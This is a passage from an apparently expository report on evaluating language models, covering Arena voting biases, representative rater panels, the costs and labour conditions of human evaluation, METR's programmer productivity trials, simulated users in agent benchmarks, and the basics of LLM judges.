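Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing on Arena, though the site had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena has changed its rules on retired models and now keeps a public list of those it has withdrawn from contests.

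### Who votes, and for what

Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, warned that nobody knew who the voters were, because the site required no sign-in. He found that they disliked refusals and that many prompts were riddles, role-play or attempts to find out which model was answering. In a sample of 33,000 conversations cited by Singh and colleagues, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Most conversations also produce no vote, since the 82 million votes could cover at most about 12% of the 700 million conversations that Arena reports.

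Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters reward replies that look impressive, and cites a winning reply that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge competes with Arena for customers, so it has a reason to find fault. Random voting would also produce about the same rate of disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's finding that the better model won 82% of the votes in the median pair of early Arena models. Surge may have checked mostly close contests, or its staff may have cared more about accuracy than the voters did.

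LMArena defends its voters by saying that they ask about things that matter to them and include experts a labelling firm couldn't hire. But like other users, they are better at judging whether a reply is useful than whether it is true.

Dishonest votes are another risk. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which attackers worked out which model had written a reply and voted for their favorite. The site uses bot detection and limits the number of votes from each internet address, but outsiders can't see how well these defenses work.

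Arena has tried to make its votes more representative of ordinary use. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into head-to-head comparisons, and those votes have counted toward the rankings since May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these chats have longer and harder prompts, but they also created two biases. Voters favored the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them, much as it does with style.

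Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out tasks with tools. A leaderboard it launched in June 2026 also uses signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or correct the agent.

### A recruited panel

An evaluator can also choose the voters. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, does this for HUMAINE, a ranking that Petrova and colleagues built from conversations in which each participant talked with two unnamed models. They recruited participants from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain, then weighted the results to match census data.

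Weighting votes to match the population can change which model wins. Suppose people under 35 cast half the votes on a site but make up 30% of adults. If a model wins 60% of their votes against a rival and 45% of everyone else's, it wins 52.5% overall. With votes weighted to match the adult population, it wins only 49.5%.

Age did affect rankings in HUMAINE, where Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups. A site with mostly young voters would have overrated it for older users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found similar divisions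 in Arena's data, where preferences between the same two models often differed substantially from group to group.

A balanced panel has weaknesses too. HUMAINE's participants sign up for paid studies, and weighting by age can't correct for traits the researchers didn't record, such as education or experience with AI. Because the participants had to think of something to talk about, 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help. A company choosing a coding assistant would learn more from Arena. Prolific also sells access to panels like this one, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that open voting sites are unrepresentative.

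The panel is also far smaller. HUMAINE's published results use about 24,000 comparisons. These were enough to give the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 95.6% probability of being the best of 28, but too few to separate many of the lower-ranked models. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay and the whole set about £54,000. At that rate, Arena's 82 million votes would have cost about £185 million.

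## What makes human evaluation expensive and slow?

HUMAINE's comparisons were cheap, at about £2.25 each in pay. A comparison that takes a doctor or an accountant an hour costs at least 30 times as much, and a study still needs hundreds of comparisons.

### The parts of the bill

The pay for a study is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{pay} = n \times t \times w$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments, $t$ the hours each one takes and $w$ the hourly pay. A developer needs about 780 votes to detect a true win rate of 55%, by the formula given earlier. If raters take five minutes per vote and earn $25 an hour, the votes take 65 hours and cost $1,625. If each vote takes an expert an hour at $100, they take 780 hours and cost $78,000. The second study costs 48 times as much for the same statistical power.

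Not every paid judgment produces a usable vote, and some costs come before the first vote. If $u$ is the usable share and $F$ covers recruiting, training and writing instructions, the total is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{n \times t \times w}{u} + F$$

Suppose raters call a tie on a fifth of the pairs. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests how well models judge answers about very long videos, made 10% of its human raters' items easy attention checks and discarded all the work of anyone who failed. If an evaluator does the same and loses a tenth of the remaining votes to failed checks, $u$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 65%, and 780 usable votes require about 1,200 paid judgments. The cheap study now costs $2,500, and two hours of paid training for 20 raters adds $1,000, bringing the total to more than twice the original estimate. The expert study now costs $120,000, not including recruitment.

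Recruiting experts can take a lot of work. For *GDPval*, OpenAI wanted people with at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. Candidates then had to get through a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Most developers would pay an agency to do this. According to Asplund's investor research piece *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and grade models, charges AI companies $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs.

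Each study also answers only one question. A developer with four candidate versions, four languages and five subject areas has 80 combinations to test. At 780 votes per combination, pay would total $130,000 for quick judgments or $6.24 million for expert ones. The expert judgments would take about 31 people working full time for a year. No developer needs to test every combination, but testing even a small share of them is expensive.

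### What real studies spend

The time per judgment varies even more than the pay. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked models' answers against known correct ones. Together they produced 10,800 labels, each working about six hours for a $75 gift card, so a label took about six seconds and cost about two cents. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), judging a piece of writing feedback took a median of 82 seconds. For *F-Actor* (2026), 12 researchers each needed 56 minutes to rate 60 dialogues, which the paper presents as a reason to use automatic measures. That is only about 11 hours in total, but it is too much to repeat for every version if a team wants to test a new one each day.

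In the study of legal work by Yang and colleagues, the median time was 1.9 minutes for a pairwise comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. A budget based on those medians would be too small, because a minority of judgments took far longer than the rest. The 51 lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments, an average of 4.8 minutes each, even after the researchers excluded 56 recorded times of over half an hour. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms, who worked for free, and $125 for the others. These figures imply that the large-firm lawyers worked only about 21 hours, or 9% of the time, but accounted for 43% of the value.

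These figures give more realistic prices for 780 judgments, still without overhead:

| Kind of judgment | Time each | Hourly rate | Cost of 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students check answers against a key (*Flaw or Artifact?*) | 6 seconds | $12.50 | $16 |
| Raters compare answers about long videos (*PlaylistEval*) | 7–11 minutes | $8.23 | $750–$1,180 |
| Lawyers compare two documents (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | $125 | $3,100 |
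| Professionals compare finished work (time from *GDPval*, Mercor's prices from Asplund) | 1 hour | $60–$200 | $46,800–$156,000 |

*Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. At that top rate, 780 judgments taking two hours each would cost $780,000.

Hiring more people can speed up a large job, but only up to a point. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes how 23 people converted Korean professional exams into a benchmark in eight working days, for about $14,000. But practising experts have other jobs. If 30 of them can each spare five hours a week, 780 hours of judging takes more than five weeks, and by then the developer may have a newer candidate model. Hiring 60 would halve the wait but double the cost of recruiting and training the experts.

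### Whether a cheaper method gives the same answer

Evaluators can also save money by asking for a different kind of judgment. Popp and colleagues, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, compared six methods on the same eight texts, two from each of four models. Twenty participants judged the texts for honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower qualities such as correctness and fluency. Five gave scores from 1 to 5, five answered yes-or-no questions, five picked the best and worst of four texts at a time, and five compared every possible pair. The researchers also interviewed all twenty and collected their written comments, but didn't price these last two methods.

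Participants earned €12 an hour. The researchers used the results to estimate how many people a full study of the four models would need:

| Method | Average session | People needed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

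Pairwise comparison costs 22 times as much as scoring here, mostly because it needs nine times as many people. That number is very uncertain because it depends on differences measured with five people per method. The sessions are also longer, partly because the design compares every pair. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs for $k$ texts, so this quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows. Each of the 28 pairs took about 2.2 minutes, while scoring a single text took 3.3. A developer comparing a new model with an old one has only one pair per prompt, so it would avoid most of this extra cost. This also helps reconcile the study with the lawyers' results, in which pairwise comparison was quicker.

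All four methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral's model last. Pairwise comparison put the German model Luminous-Base second, while the other three methods put Llama 2 second. The researchers conclude that the choice of method can change the result, but with so few raters, chance could easily have swapped second and third place. Their data are better evidence that any reasonable method will detect a large difference between models.

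The interviews revealed problems that the scores couldn't show. Nearly half the participants found it hard to say whether a text was "honest", partly because they didn't know what the model had intended. Many also needed a supervisor to explain the task. Raters in a large online study, with no supervisor to ask, would probably have guessed.

### Why better models cost more to judge

As models improve, the differences between them tend to shrink, so detecting them takes more votes. At the expert rate, the 194 votes needed to detect a 60% win rate cost $19,400, and the 4,900 needed to detect a 52% win rate cost $490,000. A developer whose new model is only slightly better than the last may spend more on proving the improvement than the knowledge is worth.

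Better models also do longer tasks, which take longer to check. The tasks in *GDPval* would take a professional seven hours on average, and comparing two attempts took more than an hour. If checking still took a seventh as long as the work, comparing two week-long projects would take nearly six hours, and 780 such comparisons would cost about $446,000. The real ratio could be lower, because a program can test some of an agent's code, or higher, because finding a wrong assumption in a financial model may mean redoing much of the analysis.

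Models can help with the checking. For *PlaylistEval*, a model picked out the relevant moments in each video so that raters didn't have to watch hours of footage. The software also underlined the differences between the two answers. Even so, a judgment took 7 to 11 minutes, and raters who see only the moments a model selected can't tell whether it missed an important one.

As models improve, the pool of qualified judges also shrinks. Almost anyone could spot the gibberish that early models often produced, but it takes a specialist to spot a subtle error in a plausible treatment plan.

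Finally, a developer has to buy new judgments for every model. A benchmark's answer key can be reused for any number of models, but a vote between two emails is almost no help in judging a third model's email. OpenAI had three experts judge each of three attempts at 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work per model, and OpenAI tested seven models. It could reuse the tasks and the human professionals' work it compared the models' work with, but not the experts' judgments.

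### Who does the work and what it pays

Demand for harder judgments has split the labour market. At the top are networks of professionals such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares them to Uber and says they pay some people hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) says recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026.

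Such offers are unusual. In early December 2026 the median advertised rate for training and evaluating models was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which draws on some 3,300 rates from 49 platforms. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding work. Rates differ widely between platforms. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to people in the United States, the job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These broad categories probably mix very different jobs, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work anyone gets.

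Mercor's totals suggest that most people on its platform don't earn much from it. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company pays contractors more than $2 million a day. An investigation by The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese, reports that about 30,000 professionals work there each week. If both figures describe the same period, the average is under $500 a week each, though it's unclear whether that reflects high pay for a few hours or low pay for many.

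Generalists hired in large groups earn much less. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta and offered the contractors similar work for lower pay. According to a summary in Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, more than 5,000 people had worked on the project at its peak, and the new work paid $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor disputed some details of the report without saying which, and stressed that the work is temporary.

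Google hires raters for its chatbot, Gemini, through contractors such as GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation for which The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. They said pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom have advanced degrees. The first full-time super raters had earned $28 to $32, according to Outlook Business. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that those hired through staffing agencies took home only about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages.

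In these two cases, at least, expert rates have risen to hundreds of dollars for scarce skills while pay for general rating has fallen. Automation may explain part of the fall. According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system that could rate replies automatically.

### The costs that raters bear

Raters' unpaid time doesn't appear in a developer's budget. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union group AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Respondents reported median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received any pay for such time. Adding eight unpaid hours to a 29-hour week would reduce $15 an hour to less than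 $12. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for all raters.

The work can also stop without notice and start again at short notice. Josh Dzieza of The Verge spoke with dozens of workers, according to Longreads. One of them, whom the article calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours, and she liked the work and the pay. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. When Mercor offered her another project, she signed the contract 45 minutes before an induction meeting on a Sunday evening.

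Raters who complain have little protection. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP (2025) that most are freelancers or have short contracts, and that they lack the rights of employees. Almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several complained about pay. Google says that its suppliers employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions.

Some of the work is also disturbing, because someone must read harmful replies to confirm that they are harmful. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer, told The Guardian that she took a GlobalLogic job as a "writing analyst" and ended up moderating violent and sexual material full time. She had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said this led to panic attacks. At one point, Fraizer reports, she received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She didn't sign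 it, and the work stayed the same. Conditions can be worse in poorer countries. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites 2024 reports in which data workers in Kenya described very low wages, insecure jobs and exposure to unsafe content.

Time pressure affects the developer's results as well as the raters. One GlobalLogic worker said her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. If the shorter limit made a fifth of the votes random, a study that needed 783 votes would need about 1,220 by the earlier calculation, but they would take 305 hours instead of 392. The study would still be cheaper, so a company that considered only random errors would have good reason to shorten the limit.

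Hurried raters probably make errors that lean in the same direction. A false claim takes seconds to read and much longer to check, so a tight time limit favours replies that sound right, and paying for more ratings won't correct that. Raters who lack the necessary knowledge have the same problem. Google's contractors could once skip prompts outside their expertise, but in December 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One worker described entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer without any medical training. Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many data points and don't directly affect its models.

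### When a human judgment is worth its price

A language model can judge the same material within a day and for far less money. Suppose a judge model costs $1 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies price text) and reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, source files and finished work for each judgment. Each judgment would cost 5 cents, and all 780 would cost $39, compared with $78,000 for the experts. At 20 times the price, the total would still be only $780.

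*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the experts in *GDPval* with a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This model and two other small models agreed with one another 72–77% of the time, depending on the pair, but that doesn't show that experts would agree with them. OpenAI's own automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI still recommends human graders and doesn't consider the automated one a full substitute.

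How much accuracy a developer gives up by using a model instead of human graders depends on what it needs to know. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models' marks with those that teaching assistants had given up to 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the projects 41 points out of 100 lower on average, yet its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74). It would be very unreliable for deciding who should pass but reasonable for ranking the projects. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points too low on average, but their correlation with the assistants' was 0.46, so it ranked the projects poorly. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, which worked from a slightly different rubric and couldn't see what happened when the code ran, but nobody would have known about either problem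 without the assistants' marks.

Human judgments are therefore worth paying for as a check on a cheap automated judge, and a small sample may be enough for that. They are also hard to replace when a developer wants to know what people like or understand. For a release decision, the developer can compare the price of a study with the cost of a mistake. Suppose an automated judge would pick the worse of two models 20% of the time and a human study 5% of the time. The human study then lowers the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points, so at $78,000 it pays for itself if a wrong choice would cost more than $520,000. The $1,625 study, if it were equally accurate, would pay for itself if a wrong choice cost more than about $11,000, which is very little for a company whose assistant has millions of users.

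## What do tests with real users show that benchmarks miss?

Even an accurate automated judge reads only what the model wrote. How useful an assistant is to someone also depends on what they ask, what they leave out, and whether they understand and believe the reply. A benchmark doesn't measure these things, because its author has already decided which facts matter and put them in the prompt, and the test ends as soon as the model answers.

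A benchmark prompt for a supplier's email about a late order would give the new delivery date and tell the model not to offer a discount. A real supplier might type "tell client order is late" and forget to include the date. The model then has to ask for the date or guess it, and the supplier has to notice a wrong guess before sending the email.

A user gets a good result only if every step succeeds, so the success rates multiply. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the facts it needs, and never without them. If users supply those facts 70% of the time, and understand and act on a correct answer 80% of the time, they get a good result only 53% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.80$). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add about two percentage points. A model that asked good questions, so that it had the facts 90% of the time, would add about 15, but a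 benchmark that supplies every fact would not measure this improvement.

Bean and colleagues found that models that identified medical conditions well on their own were far less helpful to members of the public. A written test case lists the relevant symptoms, but a patient has to guess which ones to mention and then decide how seriously to take the reply.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks fail to measure how well a model fits their workflow and style. But the volunteers came from social media and only 6% were non-technical, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

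The same researchers also took 200 programming problems from two benchmarks and rewrote them for four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Language models then judged two models' answers from each user's point of view. In one pairing, a model won 3% of the beginner's comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. Rewording the problems without personalising them raised its share only to 6%. The experiment shows how much the wording of a test can affect which model wins, but it doesn't show what beginners prefer, because no real beginners took part.

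### Programmers who felt faster than they were

In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of AI use with 16 experienced programmers doing their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they knew well, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

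The programmers expected AI to save time, and afterwards they thought it had. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the estimates and the result were:

| Estimate or result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
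| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds. Users' approval had misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, and a satisfaction survey of these programmers would have been just as misleading.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they often knew things about the code that the AI didn't.

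Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a code change correctly but typically left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that tested only the core would have counted these attempts as successes, even though a programmer would still have had to add the missing parts.

The slowdown doesn't apply to all programming. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, AI cut the time people needed to build a very basic web server by 56%. The METR trial was also small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers reported their own times, and the models they used are now very old. The gap between how much faster programmers felt and their measured speed is the more lasting result, because a better model doesn't make its users better at estimating how long the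 work would have taken without it.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The margins of error ran from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning programmers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

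The main problem, which more data wouldn't have solved, was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

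METR concludes that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing tasks and people and estimated a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

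Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task took when they did something else while an agent worked. Asking them for an overall impression is easier, but the first trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked about gains in both speed and value, and warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR still considers surveys useful alongside other evidence because they are cheap.

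A developer deciding whether to release a model can avoid part of this problem. It needs to know whether the new model is better than the old one, so it can assign one of the two at random, and nobody has to work without AI. But a precise trial is expensive. The first trial's margin of error was about 18 points either way, and reducing it to five points would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,400. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, and the trial could still miss a modest improvement.

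### Work graded by the people who need it

Developers can learn something about a model's usefulness more cheaply by giving it real work and asking the people who need that work to grade the results. Hong reports that when Epoch AI did this with its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

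The index can still be useful for comparing models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, and the two tied when Epoch graded their work by hand in October. So models with close benchmark scores are sometimes equally useful to Epoch. An overall score can also hide differences in particular skills. GPT-6 Astra led the index partly because of its mathematics results, but it was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

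The hand grading has weaknesses too. Epoch is a single employer, and the October results covered only five kinds of task, so one or two unusual results could move an average considerably. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Those tasks include chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, which have little in common with planning a research project or designing a chart for Epoch. A model's result on one of these tests may therefore be a poor guide to its result on the other.

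A model can also do well on hard tasks but misjudge what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for, and that most of the feedback has been negative. This is one blogger's reading of other people's reactions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman also said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

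Epoch's graders judged finished work, so their results don't show how the models would have done if a colleague had corrected them along the way. A colleague might have fixed a poor draft in two minutes, or spent an afternoon on it without success.

### Turning users' complaints into automatic tests

A benchmark can test for some weaknesses that people used to find by chance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from simple mistakes by new models that users had posted on X and Reddit. The researchers, who work at Google, sorted these mistakes into types and wrote new questions of each type. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers included a question only if people could solve it without expertise, a wrong answer would look absurd, and at least one of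 five models failed it at least once in four tries.

The finished test has 544 questions in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions, they succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of the groups.

If a model answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it 20 of them has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer ($1 - 0.97^{20}$). A user would notice the mistake and then have to wonder about the other 19 answers. On an ordinary benchmark, the same model would score 97% and look almost perfect.

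Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Some model had already failed each of the original questions, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead used 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, regardless of how models do, and it also found consistent weaknesses.

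These tests can replace much of the human checking, because a program can repeat hundreds of questions for every new version of a model. People were still needed to find the mistakes and confirm that the questions were easy. *HumanSightBench* also treats good perception as only a prerequisite for reliable help with images. If someone photographs the wrong side of a medicine box, a model that read every label in the test correctly might still not help them unless it notices the problem and asks for another picture.

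### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

OpenAI's replays of old conversations stop after the new model's first reply because nobody is there to respond. If another language model plays the user, the conversation can continue, and a developer can run thousands of such conversations overnight.

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, works this way. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop who wants, for example, to change a booking. The agent has to follow company policy and use software tools to make the change. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state.

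Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the benchmark's 165 tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 participants and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. For each type of behavior, such as expressing uncertainty, they compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

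If people express uncertainty in 10% of their messages and a simulator does so in 30%, the similarity score is 50. The researchers averaged such scores into four measures of behavior, then combined them with measures of how closely the agent's success rates and service ratings with the simulator matched those with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

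The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale and how human it seemed by 55%. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena weren't reliably better at imitating users.

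But the human participants were paid to act out a written request. Someone who has really missed a flight may be more impatient and worse at explaining the problem, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be wider than the study suggests.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's score depends on which model simulates the user. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer that changed simulators between versions of its agent could mistake this difference for progress.

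The researchers then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. With a simulated customer, the agent's success rates at these levels ran from 0% to 100% in equal steps, for an average of 50%. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages were close, but the results at particular levels differed more. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed every time with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

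Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how they were selected. The researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five attempts, and some of those failures were probably bad luck that another five attempts wouldn't have repeated. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although each level contained only three tasks.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't reveal a difference like this because it produces a single success rate.

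*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for simulated users. The study used 909 conversations in which people worked with a model on mathematics or a document. When simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. The researchers call these simulators a practical alternative to human evaluation.

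Their result is compatible with the less favorable ones, because simulators can rank assistants in roughly the right order even if they rate all of them too highly. Simulated users therefore seem good enough for screening early versions of a model and finding conversations that go badly wrong. Success rates measured with simulated users are much less reliable for predicting how a model will do with customers, and a developer that wants realistic user profiles still has to study real users first.

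### Where benchmarks are enough

People add little to a test when a program can check everything that matters about the result. If a user wants a proof and a computer has verified it, the proof is correct whether or not the user understands it. Clearly defined office work can come close to this. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, although it had many examples to copy.

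In the study by Zhou and colleagues, whether the database ended up in the correct state had little to do with how people rated the service. A customer may be reasonably satisfied with an agent that correctly refuses a refund and explains why, but dissatisfied with one that makes the right change after asking ten needless questions. The shop needs to know about both the database and the customer, and even an exact automatic check covers only the database.

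For tasks without an exact check, there seems to be no large study of how well benchmark scores predict what users achieve. Indirect evidence suggests that the scores are a good guide to progress over several generations of models, because people's ratings of the models' work have risen along with them. In the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance work, the best model's success rate has risen from 2.5% when the test came out to the 15.8% mentioned earlier, partly because of better software around the model. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers on over 3,000 tasks typical of their jobs, and found rapid improvement across a wide range of them.

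Benchmarks are probably a weaker guide when a developer is choosing between a candidate model and a slightly older one, as is usually the case. The difference in scores may matter less than tone, misunderstandings or the need for corrections, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, since a model that can't read a label will seldom help someone who needs it read. But users can sometimes make up for a weakness by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake.

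## Can a language model do the judging instead?

When a program can't check a reply exactly, a developer can still avoid hiring raters by having a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the reply. A typical reward model learns its standards from raters' choices, but an LLM judge can follow written criteria, which a developer can change in minutes.

### How an LLM judge works

To compare the supplier's two emails, a program sends the judge a prompt containing the supplier's request, both emails, the criteria and the answer format. The criteria might require the judge to look for the new date, penalise any promise the supplier didn't mention, and ignore length. The judge writes a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie, and the program records the verdict.

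Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were the first to test the method systematically. They also had the judge score one reply at a time. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models. With ten models, the judge scores ten replies to each prompt instead of comparing 45 pairs. However, single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift if the judge changes.

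The order of the replies often influences the judge, so a careful evaluator runs every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A reply wins only if the judge picks it both times, and anything else counts as a tie. This doubles the cost. With many comparisons, the evaluator can instead randomize the order, as with human raters.

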